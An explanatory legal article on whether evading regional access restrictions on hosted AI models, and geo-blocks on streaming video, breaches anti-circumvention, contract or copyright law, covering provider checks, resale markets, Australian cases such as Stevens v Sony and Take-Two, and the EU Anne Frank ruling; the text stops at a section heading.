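# Anti-circumvention law, regional restrictions on AI models, and red-teamers who test across borders

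## What are regional restrictions on AI models, and which laws might forbid evading them?

Regional restrictions on AI models are the rules and technical checks that a provider (the company that runs a model and sets its terms of use) uses to deny people or firms access to the model, or to some of its features, because of where they are or, for firms, who owns them. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does not offer it in China or Russia. OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries they serve and turn away users elsewhere. Most of the restricted models are hosted, meaning that they stay on the provider's servers and users reach them through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can decide each time whether to answer.

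Many people evade these restrictions, most of them to write code or run a business. A much smaller number are red-teamers, who probe a model for harmful or unreliable behaviour in order to report it. Some of them work in a country, or for an employer, that the provider will not serve. Whether they break the law by getting past the restriction depends on the law in question. One candidate is copyright law, which since the late 1990s has separately prohibited bypassing the technical locks that protect copyright works. Lawyers have argued for years over whether that prohibition covers a viewer who disguises her location to watch a film sold only abroad. A location check in front of an AI model resembles this case, but less closely than it first appears.

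### How a provider judges where a user is

The simplest check uses the IP address, the number a device attaches to its traffic so that replies can reach it. Network operators hold these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match the blocks to countries. When a request arrives, the provider's server looks up the address and either serves or refuses the request. This is called a geo-block, and it locates a machine rather than a person. In 2025, Google notified users of Colab, its service for running code on remote computers, that the restriction depended on the region of the Colab machine, not the user's location.

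A VPN (virtual private network) exploits that gap. The user's device sends its traffic to a relay in another country, which passes it on under its own address, so the provider sees a visitor from the relay's country. The provider's location check runs as designed but identifies the wrong country, which will matter when a court has to decide whether anyone "bypassed" the check.

Providers therefore collect other evidence, most of which a VPN doesn't change. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that registering for Claude requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Anthropic tells customers that a card's billing address must match the card's country of origin. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block anyone who uses a payment method from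 outside its supported countries.

Since April 2026 Anthropic has also asked some users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show an original government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents.

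An identity document is better evidence of who someone is than of where they are. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, collected complaints in *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (October 2026) from people who had lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and others were in Georgia and Armenia. Meduza found no mention of nationality or citizenship in Anthropic's regional policy, and Anthropic had not commented. The evidence is too thin to infer a secret nationality rule, because the complaints come from social media and some holders of Chinese passports passed the same check. The check can also follow access from an unsupported area or unauthorised resale, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). At least some of the people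 who face it were therefore already under suspicion, and the passport may have been only the last of several signals. Whether or not such a rule exists, the uncertainty is a practical problem for honest testers whose passports might count against them.

A reseller gets around many more checks than a VPN does. It holds its own account with the provider and forwards its customers' requests, so the address, phone number, card and identity document all belong to the reseller or to whoever opened the account for it. Each check may pass without revealing the real user. The provider can still observe behaviour, such as one account sending far more traffic than a single person could, or many accounts acting in coordination.

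### Countries, owners and features

The simplest kind of restriction leaves out a whole country. OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API, and it may block or suspend the accounts of people who use the service anywhere else or offer it to others there. The rule depends on where people are when they use the service, so customers who opened an account at home may have trouble logging in when they travel to an unsupported place. Google's similar list for its Gemini API and AI Studio, a browser tool for trying out its models, omits mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia. Afghanistan is on OpenAI's list but not Google's, which suggests that at least some omissions reflect a company's own choice rather than a law that binds all American providers alike.

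Restrictions based on ownership apply to a firm even when it operates abroad. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic announced, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), that it would refuse organisations subject to control from places where it does not sell, "regardless of where they operate". The rule applies whenever companies with their headquarters in those places own more than half of an organisation, whether they hold the shares themselves or through other firms. Anthropic's stated reason was that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who focuses on the AI industry and has spent 15 years at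 international law firms in China, said that no major US AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. He expected a modest commercial effect at first. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could all be affected, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic restated the rule in a policy that came into force on 12 November 2026, and Russian media took it for a new ban. Meduza, in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), compared the November list of supported countries with the one from May and found them identical. Under the rules as Meduza sets them out, three groups may not use Claude:

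- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered in such a region, together with their employees, even employees who work in a supported one;
- companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

Under this wording, a security researcher in Paris who works for a Shanghai firm may not use Claude, while a Chinese citizen in Paris who works for a French laboratory may. The researcher at the Shanghai firm doesn't need a VPN, because her IP address is French and the geo-block doesn't stop her. If she gets an account, it is because Anthropic doesn't know who employs her, which looks more like a false statement or a broken promise than like bypassing a technical barrier. Much of the argument about circumvention does not apply to restrictions of this sort.

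A provider may also withhold one product or feature in some places and supply the rest. Under the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), developers could use only the paid services in applications offered to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The restriction depended on the users' location. Google's current list of regions directs people outside the listed countries to try the same Gemini API through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. A model that is blocked on one service may still be available through another, so a tester who is refused access should check the provider's other services before asking whether the law forbids evading the restriction.

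### The resale market and the providers' response

Most public information about large-scale evasion concerns access to Claude from China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (*Wired*, June 2026) reports that people there can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a VPN and a foreign phone number and payment method. The same precautions often fail with Claude, because Anthropic bans accounts it suspects people in China control. Demand has moved to intermediaries that Chinese developers call transfer stations. These are servers abroad that forward a customer's request to Anthropic as if it were their own and send back the reply.

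Qian describes a trade in which some people supply accounts, others run the stations, others resell access on shopping sites, and hardly anyone does all three. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies. Prices can be as low as a tenth of Anthropic's. The discount comes partly from splitting subscriptions and farming free credit, and partly from stolen cards, though nobody has measured how much the stolen cards contribute. Some developers say the real profit comes from selling logs of customers' prompts and the model's answers, but Qian could not verify how common this is.

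She reports that a transfer station's customer cannot tell which model produced an answer, which ought to worry a red-teamer more than any legal point. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 such intermediaries and found widespread substitution of cheaper models. On a medical benchmark, access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37.00%, compared with 83.82% through Google's official API. A safety finding obtained this way may describe a different model, and the test prompts, which may themselves be dangerous, end up on a stranger's server.

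Chang wrote in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (July 2026) that two large firms, Ant Group and ByteDance, had reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude, and that Anthropic had stepped up detection. The News International, in *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), attributes the account to unnamed sources who spoke to the *Financial Times*, so it remains an allegation.

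The providers have closed most of these routes on paper. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to resell the service without approval or to help anyone else try to do so, and require them to cooperate when Anthropic asks who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also covers people who get access through cloud companies and authorised resellers, with penalties ranging from a warning to loss of the account. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI reviews third-party services that connect users directly to its models, and it requires them to meet its safeguards and investigate suspected violations, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

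It is hard to tell how well these measures work, because people who evade them don't tell the provider. Michael Aciman, a spokesman for Anthropic, told *Wired* that the company uses a range of evolving detection systems and has worked to disrupt proxy networks. Qian thinks every new check has created a matching trade in evasion, and that a new proxy can replace a banned one within hours. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* ("A brief history of Claude account bans") reports, from Anthropic's share prospectus, that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later judged to have broken its policies or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. The figure covers every kind of breach, and nobody outside the company knows what share was regional, but it does show that Anthropic often discovers breaches only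 after the customer has paid.

### Why the law protects locks as well as works

Copyright gives an author control over certain acts, chiefly copying a work, adapting it, performing it in public and communicating it to the public. It does not cover reading a book or watching a film at home. In the 1990s publishers began to sell works in digital form, which anyone could copy perfectly at no cost, and they protected their files with encryption and passwords. These locks stop most people, but one skilled person can break a lock and share the method with everyone else, so publishers wanted legal protection for the locks themselves.

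The WIPO Copyright Treaty was adopted in December 1996 at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Under Article 11, each member state must have "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" for cases in which somebody circumvents an effective technological measure. This duty covers only measures that authors use in connection with the exercise of their copyright and that restrict acts which neither the author nor the law has permitted. Anthropic's published reasons for its ownership rule concern espionage, military use and commercial rivalry, and a restriction with such aims arguably has little to do with exercising an author's rights. But the treaty sets only a minimum, and several national legislatures went further, so the exact words of each statute matter more than the treaty.

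Statutes usually call a lock of this kind a technological protection measure, or TPM; EU law uses the term "technological measure". They draw two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first is between access controls and copy controls. An access control determines whether a person can reach the work, as a password does on a newspaper's archive. A copy control limits what people can do with the work once they have access, as when a video player shows a film but doesn't let viewers save it. A geo-block, if it is a TPM at all, is most naturally an access control, because it only admits or refuses users.

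Anti-circumvention laws also differ in the conduct they forbid. A legislature can ban bypassing a lock, supplying tools and services for bypassing it, or both. Section 1201 of the US copyright code bans the supply of tools for defeating either access controls or copy controls, but it bans the act of bypassing only for access controls. Someone who bypasses a copy control to copy unlawfully is already infringing copyright, and Congress preferred to leave alone people who do it to make a copy that qualifies as fair use.

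Whether a tool is banned generally depends on its purpose. An ordinary VPN has many uses unrelated to copyright, such as privacy and secure access to an employer's network, while a transfer station has little purpose other than getting past a provider's restrictions. If a regional check on an AI model counts as an access control, which is far from certain, the supplier of a transfer station would seem to be in a much worse legal position than an ordinary VPN company.

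A person can break anti-circumvention law without infringing copyright, because the law bans the act of bypassing an access control. Suppose a woman buys a film on an encrypted disc and breaks the encryption to watch it on a machine the studio doesn't support. She keeps no copy and shows the film to no one else, so she has done nothing that copyright law reserves to the owner. But she has bypassed an access control, and under a statute like Section 1201 that can be a wrong in itself, although American courts have disagreed about whether the bypass must have some connection with infringement. Similarly, a red-teamer who sends prompts to a hosted model and reads the answers never receives a copy of the model, so an ordinary infringement claim over his access would be weak. If copyright law reaches him for getting in, it will most likely be through the anti-circumvention rules.

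### The four questions in an anti-circumvention claim

The statutes differ in wording and in their exceptions, but a claim that somebody unlawfully bypassed an access control has to get through the same four questions everywhere:

1. Is there a work behind the measure that copyright protects?
2. Does the measure control access to that work?
3. Did the person bypass the measure, in the sense the statute gives to the word?
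4. Did the person lack the authority of the rightholder?

The claim fails if the answer to any question is no. The order of the questions is also useful, because the answers become less certain further from the cases legislators had in mind. If a thief cracks the encryption on a film service to watch without paying, the claim succeeds on all four counts: the film is a protected work, the encryption controls access to it, the thief broke the encryption, and the studio gave him no permission.

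A subscriber who pays for the same service might use a VPN to see a film licensed only for another country. The film is still a protected work. It is arguable whether the geo-block "controls access" to it in the statutory sense, since the block only checks an IP address and requires no key or password. It is also debatable whether presenting a different address bypasses the block or satisfies it. Nobody would call it circumvention if the subscriber flew to the other country and watched the film there, although the server would receive much the same information. Whether she has the copyright owner's authority is also unclear, because the studio may have licensed the film for both countries through different distributors, and she has paid one of them.

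With a hosted AI model, it is unclear whether a regional check controls access to a copyrighted work at all. A film service delivers existing works, while a model's provider keeps the model to itself and delivers answers that did not exist until the user asked for them. The provider's software or the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) may count as works, but someone using a chat window does not obviously gain access to either. If the check controls access only to a service, the claim fails whether or not using a VPN counts as circumvention. Permission to bypass the check must come from the rightholder, so a red-teamer commissioned by a government agency or a client may still lack it.

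### Three other bodies of law

Evasion that falls outside copyright may still be unlawful for other reasons, which the four questions do not cover. Computer-access laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punish people who enter a computer system without authorisation, whether or not it holds copyrighted material.

Contract law applies because users accept terms when they open an account. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, allow customers to use Claude only in compliance with the regional policy and forbid them to bypass "any of our systems or protective measures". Those measures need not protect a copyrighted work, so a VPN user could breach the terms without committing circumvention as the statutes define it.

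Export controls differ from the other restrictions because a government imposes them and the provider cannot waive them. The commercial terms forbid customers from giving access to countries or persons where US export or sanctions law prohibits it. Export controls can also bind the provider. *Wired* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model from users worldwide, a few days after releasing it, in response to export controls that the Trump administration had imposed.

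## Is it unlawful in Australia to watch geo-blocked video through a VPN?

No Australian court has decided whether a viewer breaks the law by using a VPN to watch video that a streaming service offers only in another country. Arguments about this involve two parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. Section 115A allows a court to make internet companies block foreign websites, but creates no liability for viewers. Sections 116AN to 116AP deal with circumvention, and under section 116AN a copyright owner could sue a viewer who gets past an access control. Whether the owner would win depends on a few phrases that Parliament wrote in 2006, before Netflix began streaming.

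### What a court can block under section 115A

The people who run piracy sites are often abroad, where copyright owners struggle to find or sue them. In July 2014 the Australian government published a discussion paper on the problem. The paper proposed, among other things, a way to block the sites, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 107 2014–15*. Parliament enacted the proposal as section 115A in June 2015.

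The court's order goes to the company that connects Australian customers to the site. The Act calls this company a carriage service provider, and most people call it an internet service provider, or ISP. Under the 2015 version, a copyright owner had to satisfy the Federal Court of three things:

1. the ISP gives access to an online location outside Australia;
2. that location infringes the owner's copyright, or facilitates an infringement of it;
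3. the location's primary purpose is to infringe copyright or to facilitate infringement, in Australia or anywhere else.

The court could then order the ISP to take reasonable steps to disable access, or it could refuse. The Act lists factors a judge may weigh, such as how flagrant the infringement is, whether a foreign court has already blocked the site, whether a block would be proportionate, and how it would affect other people and the public interest. The copyright owner does not have to show that the ISP did anything wrong. Australia told the World Trade Organization, in a note that WIPO reproduces, that this was a "no-fault remedy" with "an intentionally high threshold".

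The parties to the case are the copyright owner, the ISP and, if it asks to join, the operator of the site, but not viewers. A customer who reaches a blocked site through a VPN does not disobey the order, which binds only the ISP, but what she does on the site may still infringe copyright.

Both main parties supported the 2015 bill, though Mark Dreyfus, speaking for the opposition, acknowledged that some copyright owners found the "primary purpose" test too high. Parliament lowered the test in December 2018, so a court can now block a site if its primary purpose or primary effect is to infringe copyright or facilitate infringement. The copyright owner can also ask the court to order a search engine to stop showing results that lead to the site. The court now presumes that the site is outside Australia unless someone proves otherwise. An order can also cover new addresses for the same site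 if the owner and the ISP agree on them in writing.

Film and television companies have used the section most. In *Protecting copyright across borders with section 115 of the Copyright Act* (2024), the law firm Hamilton Locke counted the May 2024 case *Roadshow Films Pty Limited v Telstra Limited* (2024) as the sixteenth that Roadshow Films had brought. The court granted the injunction. Blocked sites tend to come back under new names. In November 2025, the studios returned to the Federal Court in *Universal City Studios LLC v Telstra Limited (No 2)* (2025) because sites it had already blocked had reappeared at new addresses and the existing procedure for adding addresses was too slow.

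### Could a court block a VPN?

A VPN can help with infringement by taking a customer to a piracy site that her ISP has blocked, or to a lawful foreign service, such as the American version of Netflix, that has no licence to show a particular film in Australia. Section 115A covers sites that "facilitate" infringement, so some people feared in 2015 that copyright owners would try to have VPNs blocked. According to Computerworld, the consumer body ACCAN told the parliamentary inquiry into the bill that the law on VPNs was ambiguous and that the bill might unintentionally block them, which would harm competition and consumer choice. Senator Scott Ludlam raised a similar concern in the Senate.

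Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister, told the House of Representatives that the bill "is not intended to apply to VPNs", according to TorrentFreak's *Netflix VPN Problem?*. He argued that VPNs had many legitimate uses, especially privacy, and that the companies running them had no control over what customers did. He said the bill would not cover an Australian who uses a VPN to watch American Netflix, because infringement was not the primary purpose of Netflix in the United States. An Australian company that held the local rights could pursue the American site instead, he said, and "the big boys can sort it out between themselves". The government's explanatory memorandum described the orders as a "specific and targeted remedy" against sites that flagrantly disregard copyright.

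Most lawyers who commented at the time agreed with Turnbull about the result. Three copyright experts told The New Daily (2015) that a ban on VPNs and proxy servers was unlikely. But Jani Ihalainen, in Commsrisk's *New Australian Online Piracy Law Threatens Websites and VPNs*, thought VPNs "remain a possible target", partly because the Act does not define "primary purpose", so a court might consider either how much infringing use there was or what the service was really for.

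Turnbull's assurance does not bind a court. Judges may use ministers' speeches to help interpret a statute, but those speeches cannot displace its words, as the Federal Court of Australia repeated in *Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc v Anderson (No 2)* (2024), a case about cheating software for a video game. In 2015 the statute's wording supported Turnbull, because few people would say that an ordinary VPN exists mainly to infringe copyright. Since 2018 a copyright owner has been able to rely on a service's effect instead of its purpose, so a VPN company's good intentions are no longer decisive.

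In *From Little Things Big Things Grow*, Foong and Gray (2020) applied the new test to Turnbull's own example. American Netflix doesn't have the purpose of infringing copyright in Australia, but they argued that Netflix and the VPNs Australians use to watch it could together have the primary effect of infringing the right to communicate films to the Australian public. They argued that the Act's phrase "an online location" can cover a website and a VPN together because, under Australia's general rules of interpretation, the singular includes the plural.

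An owner would still find this case hard to win. Section 115A refers to infringement "whether or not in Australia", which suggests that a court should look at what a service does everywhere, and nearly everything American Netflix does is lawful. Foong and Gray preferred to read the section as covering only infringement in Australia, which strengthens their example because Australians who watch the American service are watching it where it isn't licensed. They conceded that nobody was likely to bring such a case, and used the example to show how broad the section's wording is.

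A more realistic target would be a service marketed mainly as a way around geo-blocks. The court has already blocked tools with some lawful uses. In 2019 it ordered ISPs to block "stream-ripping" sites, which save the sound or picture from a streamed video as a file. People can use these sites to save videos that are out of copyright, but the court found music piracy "on an industrial scale", and two of the sites had received 66.5 million and 112.4 million visits in a single month. A VPN company could distinguish itself from these sites by showing that most of its customers want privacy or a secure connection, but that argument would be weaker for a service with few such customers.

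No known order under section 115A targets a VPN. Foong and Gray complained that copyright owners and ISPs can privately agree to block additional addresses, so the full list is not open to public inspection. But these agreements may cover only new routes to a site that the court has already blocked, so they should not add a VPN to the list.

### *Stevens v Sony*

Australia's first anti-circumvention rules took effect in March 2001, and the High Court of Australia interpreted them in *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005). Sony's PlayStation game CDs carried an access code that ordinary CD burners could not copy. A chip in the console checked for the code, and the console would not run a disc without it. The codes differed between markets, so a console bought in Australia would not run a game bought in the United States. Eddy Stevens sold and installed "mod chips"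 that made a console ignore the check. Sony sued him for selling circumvention devices, but not for the pirated games he had also sold.

Using a mod chip was not unlawful under the 2001 rules, which applied to people who made, imported or sold such devices. To win under those rules, Sony had to prove that its code and chip were a technological protection measure (TPM), which the Act then defined as something designed "to prevent or inhibit the infringement of copyright". The trial judge, Ronald Sackville, ruled against Sony. An appeal court overturned his decision, reasoning that people have less reason to pirate games if the copies can't be played. All six High Court judges who heard the case agreed with Sackville.

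Four of the judges wrote a joint judgment, and its central point was timing. By the time a console refuses to run a pirated disc, the pirate has already made the copy. Sony's system stopped people from playing infringing copies but not from making them, and a general deterrent effect was not enough. Sony also argued that the console reproduced part of a game in its temporary memory, or RAM, each time someone played it. The court's own summary, *Eddy Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005), explains that this argument also failed because the game was not reproduced there "in a material form", which the Act required.

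The judges were also wary of giving copyright owners rights beyond copyright. On Sony's reading, the law would protect devices that stop people from doing lawful things. The judges gave the example of someone in Australia playing a game lawfully bought in America, which both sides accepted was not an infringement. An Australian who watched an American film through a VPN could have made much the same argument under the 2001 definition, at least if the stream itself was lawful.

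### What Parliament changed in 2006

In 2006 Parliament replaced that definition of a TPM and, for the first time, made it unlawful to circumvent an access control. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, in force since January 2005, required Australia to protect measures that control access to a work. Parliament had already widened "material form" to include any kind of storage, and Justice Kirby, who wrote separately in *Stevens*, had said that more legislation was almost certain. The Queensland Law Handbook (2026) lists three prohibited activities: circumventing an access control TPM, manufacturing a circumvention device and providing a circumvention service.

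The new definitions are in section 10, which is available on AustLII. An access control TPM is a technology that a copyright owner uses, or allows somebody else to use, "in connection with the exercise of the copyright" and that "controls access to the work". To control access, it must require "the application of information or a process" before a person can get to the work. The technology no longer has to prevent infringement. Two parliamentary committees had asked for a closer link between access controls and infringement, but the government rejected both proposals.

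Australian law makes an exception for region coding. A measure on a film or computer program loses its protection to the extent that it "controls geographic market segmentation" by stopping people in Australia from playing a non-infringing copy acquired overseas. The traveller in the *Stevens* example can therefore bring home an American disc and play it on a modified machine. A law-firm note on Mondaq gave DVD region codes as the typical case.

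In its submission on the bill, *Copyright Amendment Bill 2006* (2006), IIPA, an alliance of American copyright trade associations, welcomed the government's narrowing of the exception since an earlier draft but argued that the trade agreement gave no basis for any exception. The narrowing now makes it harder to argue that Parliament meant the exception to cover every kind of regional restriction.

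### Is a geo-block an access control?

To succeed against a viewer under section 116AN, a copyright owner must show that an access control TPM protected the film, that the viewer did something that resulted in the TPM being circumvented, and that the viewer knew or ought reasonably to have known that it would have this result. The last point would usually be easy to prove against someone who bought a VPN to watch American Netflix. The owner's permission is a defence, but under AustLII's text of the section the viewer has to prove it. The permission must cover circumventing the TPM, and an ordinary subscription is unlikely to do so. The other exceptions include one for security testing but none for private viewing.

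*Take-Two* is the best guide to how a court would treat a geo-block. Christopher Anderson had helped to develop the Infamous Mod, a program that let players cheat in the online mode of *Grand Theft Auto V*. Take-Two, the copyright owner, sued him over seven protective measures in the game.

Nicholas held that a measure must have some link with the owner's exclusive rights but need not prevent the user from infringing. He read the government's explanatory memorandum as suggesting that a block on an online newspaper article may qualify simply because the owner is making the article available to the public. He declined to decide how far this went. In this case, it was enough that unrestricted access might lead to an act within the owner's rights, such as copying the game into a player's RAM.

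Nicholas read the word "access" more strictly. A measure has to be a step in gaining access to the work, so software that removed cheats who were already playing was not an access control. But another measure ran when a player tried to move from single-player to online mode, and refused entry if it found a prohibited piece of software. Nicholas held that this was an access control TPM.

A streaming geo-block looks a lot like that entry check. Before the film starts, it checks the viewer's connection and refuses access if the connection fails. It doesn't ask for a password or a key, but neither did the check in the game, which was itself the "process" that the definition requires. The connection with copyright is also fairly clear, since communicating the film to the public is one of the owner's exclusive rights and the geo-block limits where a service does so. After *Take-Two*, a copyright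 owner has a good argument that a geo-block on a film is an access control TPM, unless the region-coding exception applies.

The owner would still have to show that a VPN circumvents the geo-block. Section 10 defines "circumvention device" and "circumvention service" but not "circumvention", which leaves open whether a viewer who presents a foreign IP address has bypassed the check or satisfied it. A judge could reasonably decide either way. Calling it a bypass fits the purpose of the provisions better, but the viewer has not broken, disabled or decrypted anything.

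### Does the region-coding exception cover streams?

If the exception applies to streaming, the geo-block is not a TPM and most of the argument about VPNs is moot. Some of the wording fits, since a streamed film is a "cinematograph film" and a geo-block divides markets by geography and prevents playback in Australia. But the exception also requires a non-infringing copy acquired overseas, and somebody who streams a film usually ends up with no copy.

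A "non-infringing" copy acquired outside Australia could be in one of two places. The first is the viewer's own device, which stores a little of the film at a time while it plays. Under the Act, any form of storage that holds at least a substantial part of a film is a copy of it, but a few seconds may not be enough. Even if they are, the copy is made in Australia, so it is odd to say that the viewer acquired it elsewhere. It may not be "non-infringing" either, if the service had no right to send the film to Australia.

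The second is the copy on the streaming service's server. It is outside Australia and presumably lawful, and the geo-block prevents people in Australia from playing it. The Act doesn't specify who must have acquired the copy, so a viewer could argue that it is enough for Netflix to have done so. This is probably the viewer's best argument, but it requires a strained reading of "acquired", which more naturally refers to buying a disc in Los Angeles and bringing it home.

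The purpose of the exception also gives the viewer some support. Parliament wanted people to be able to play films and games they had lawfully bought abroad, and a person who pays a foreign streaming service is in a similar position, at least morally. Commercial film streaming hardly existed in 2006, so Parliament's silence about it doesn't show that it meant to exclude streams. But Australian courts start from the text, and an ordinary subscription stream seems to fall outside it. A permanent download is harder to classify. If an Australian buys one while on holiday in America, the exception fits well. If she buys it from home in Melbourne through a VPN, the seller is overseas but the copy arrives in Australia, so it is unclear where she acquired it.

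The exception is also limited to films and computer programs, including games, so it does not cover music or e-books. It could be relevant to an AI model if the model counted as a computer program.

### VPN companies and ordinary infringement

Nicholas also held in *Take-Two* that section 116AN applies only to the person who does the circumventing. The claims against Anderson under that section failed because he had made and supplied the software, while the players used it. He was liable under section 116AO, which deals with devices, and the court permanently barred him from distributing the mod. In *What's in a game?*, O'Callaghan, Shueard and Cox (2025) read the decision as good news for software developers. It is less welcome for VPN users because it leaves the viewer, rather than the VPN company, as the natural defendant under section 116AN.

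For a VPN company, the relevant provision is section 116AP, which covers circumvention services. A service falls within the definition if it has little commercial purpose other than circumvention, or if it was designed mainly for that. An ordinary VPN has plenty of other purposes, but a service also qualifies if its owner promotes it as a way to circumvent a technological protection measure (TPM). If a geo-block is a TPM, a company that advertises its VPN as the way to unlock American films is therefore taking a greater risk than a competitor that sells the same technology for privacy.

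The viewer might also infringe copyright without circumventing anything. Watching a film is not an infringement, but the viewer's device makes temporary copies of it. The Act allows temporary copies that a device makes in the course of receiving a communication, unless the communication itself infringes copyright. If Netflix streams a film to Australia without holding the Australian rights, the copyright owner could argue that this exception does not apply. Netflix would be the more obvious target in that case, as Turnbull pointed out.

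### The Productivity Commission's proposal

In 2016 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic advisory body, found that geo-blocking helped companies charge Australians more for a worse service, according to LegalVision, an Australian law firm. The Commission recommended that Parliament amend the Copyright Act to state that consumers do not infringe copyright by using a VPN or similar software to get round a geo-block. It also advised the government not to sign international agreements that would prevent consumers from doing so.

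The government responded in 2017 but did not amend the law. Section 10 still contains the region-coding exception and does not mention VPNs. The amendment might not have been enough, because section 116AN gives the copyright owner a separate right to sue over circumvention, whether or not anyone infringes copyright. Declaring that VPN use is "not an infringement" would have dealt with the temporary copies but left the circumvention claim open to argument. To protect viewers fully, Parliament would also need to extend the region-coding exception to streams.

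### New Zealand and Global Mode

New Zealand's law is more favourable to viewers. Its Copyright Act 1994 keeps the link with infringement that Australia dropped in 2006. It defines a TPM as something that prevents or inhibits infringement, and excludes a measure, such as region coding, to the extent that it only controls access for non-infringing purposes. The prohibitions are also aimed at suppliers. *Copyright Bill introduced* (Brown, 2006), a mailing-list message, quotes the bill behind the present rules, which dealt with people who make, import, hire out or sell circumvention devices, services or information. In 2015 New Zealand came close to a ruling on whether such rules cover evading a geo-block. Several ISPs offered Global Mode, a built-in service that made their customers appear local to foreign streaming sites. Sky, TVNZ, MediaWorks and Lightbox, which had paid for New Zealand rights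 to many of the same programmes, went to court. The two sides settled within a few months, and the ISPs withdrew Global Mode that September. The settlement shows that a supplier may give in to a well-funded claim, but it left the legal question undecided.

### The risk to an individual viewer

It is settled that section 115A does not make it unlawful to watch anything, and that someone who plays a region-coded film bought overseas can rely on the exception. After *Take-Two*, it is also hard to argue that an access control must prevent infringement. It is still open whether disguising one's location amounts to circumvention and whether the exception can extend to streaming. If a court decided both questions against the viewer, watching American Netflix through a VPN would be a civil wrong, even for a paying subscriber. Turnbull took the view, which Computerworld also reported, that the Copyright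 Act does not make it illegal to use a VPN to reach overseas content. That reading is defensible, but he gave it in a debate about site-blocking, and it does not address the points about section 116AN.

No copyright owner is known to have sued an individual Australian for watching geo-blocked video through a VPN, though owners have pursued individuals for other things. In 2015 the company behind the film *Dallas Buyers Club* won the first ruling that Australian ISPs must hand over information about customers it suspected of infringement (Hall & Wilcox, *Copyright Update*, 2015). The court then examined the letters the company planned to send, amid concern that it would demand large settlements it could never win at trial. A claim against a VPN viewer would be worth even less, because the viewer has often paid for the video and the owner would have to win two untested legal arguments. A streaming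 service that objects to a subscriber's VPN can instead refuse the connection.

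## Does EU copyright law protect a geo-block that a VPN can defeat?

It does if the geo-block is up to date. In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting*, decided on 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a "state of the art" geo-block can be an effective technological measure, the EU's term for a TPM, even though people can get past it with a VPN. No Australian court has gone that far. The CJEU has so far ruled on this only in a dispute about a publisher, which concerned whether a website had infringed copyright by putting Anne Frank's manuscripts online. No reader was a party, and the Court did not decide whether a reader who uses a VPN breaks the law.

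### The manuscripts and the block on Dutch visitors

Anne Frank wrote her diary between 1942 and 1944, while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam. Her father published it in 1947 and later set up the Anne Frank Fonds, a Swiss foundation that now owns the copyright. That copyright has expired in Belgium and many other countries, but in the Netherlands it covers parts of the manuscripts until 2037. Izyumenko explains in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* that those parts were first published in 1986, and that when the EU harmonised copyright terms, the Netherlands kept the terms its old law had already given to works published after the author's death.

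In September 2021 the Anne Frank Stichting, a separate body that maintains the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam, published a free scholarly edition of the manuscripts online, in Dutch, with the Dutch academy of sciences and an association registered in Belgium. Visitors from the Netherlands saw a message that the site was not available there. Visitors from Belgium had to pass a second check, which listed the countries where the works were out of copyright and asked them to click a green box if they were in one of those countries or a red box if they weren't. The page included a warning that a visitor who lied was "circumventing protection measures" and might be liable for infringement.

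A reader in Amsterdam could get past both checks by using a VPN with a Belgian address and clicking the green box. The Fonds therefore argued that the publishers were still reaching the Dutch public without its permission. Article 3(1) of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) gives authors the exclusive right to authorise any "communication to the public" of their works, which includes putting them on a website. Two Dutch courts rejected the Fonds' request for an immediate order because the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch visitors out. The Fonds appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which in November 2024 referred three questions to the CJEU:

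1. Does an online publication count as a communication to the public in a country only if the publisher addresses it to the public there?
2. Can there be a communication to the public in a country that a state-of-the-art geo-block shuts out, if people there can use a VPN to get in?
3. If so, who makes that communication, the publisher or the VPN company?

The Supreme Court saw a problem with either answer to the second question. If the existence of VPNs were enough, hardly anyone could publish a work online if it was still under copyright in even one member state and the owner objected. If it were not enough, the owner might be unable to enforce its rights fully in the country where it still had them.

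### Two earlier cases

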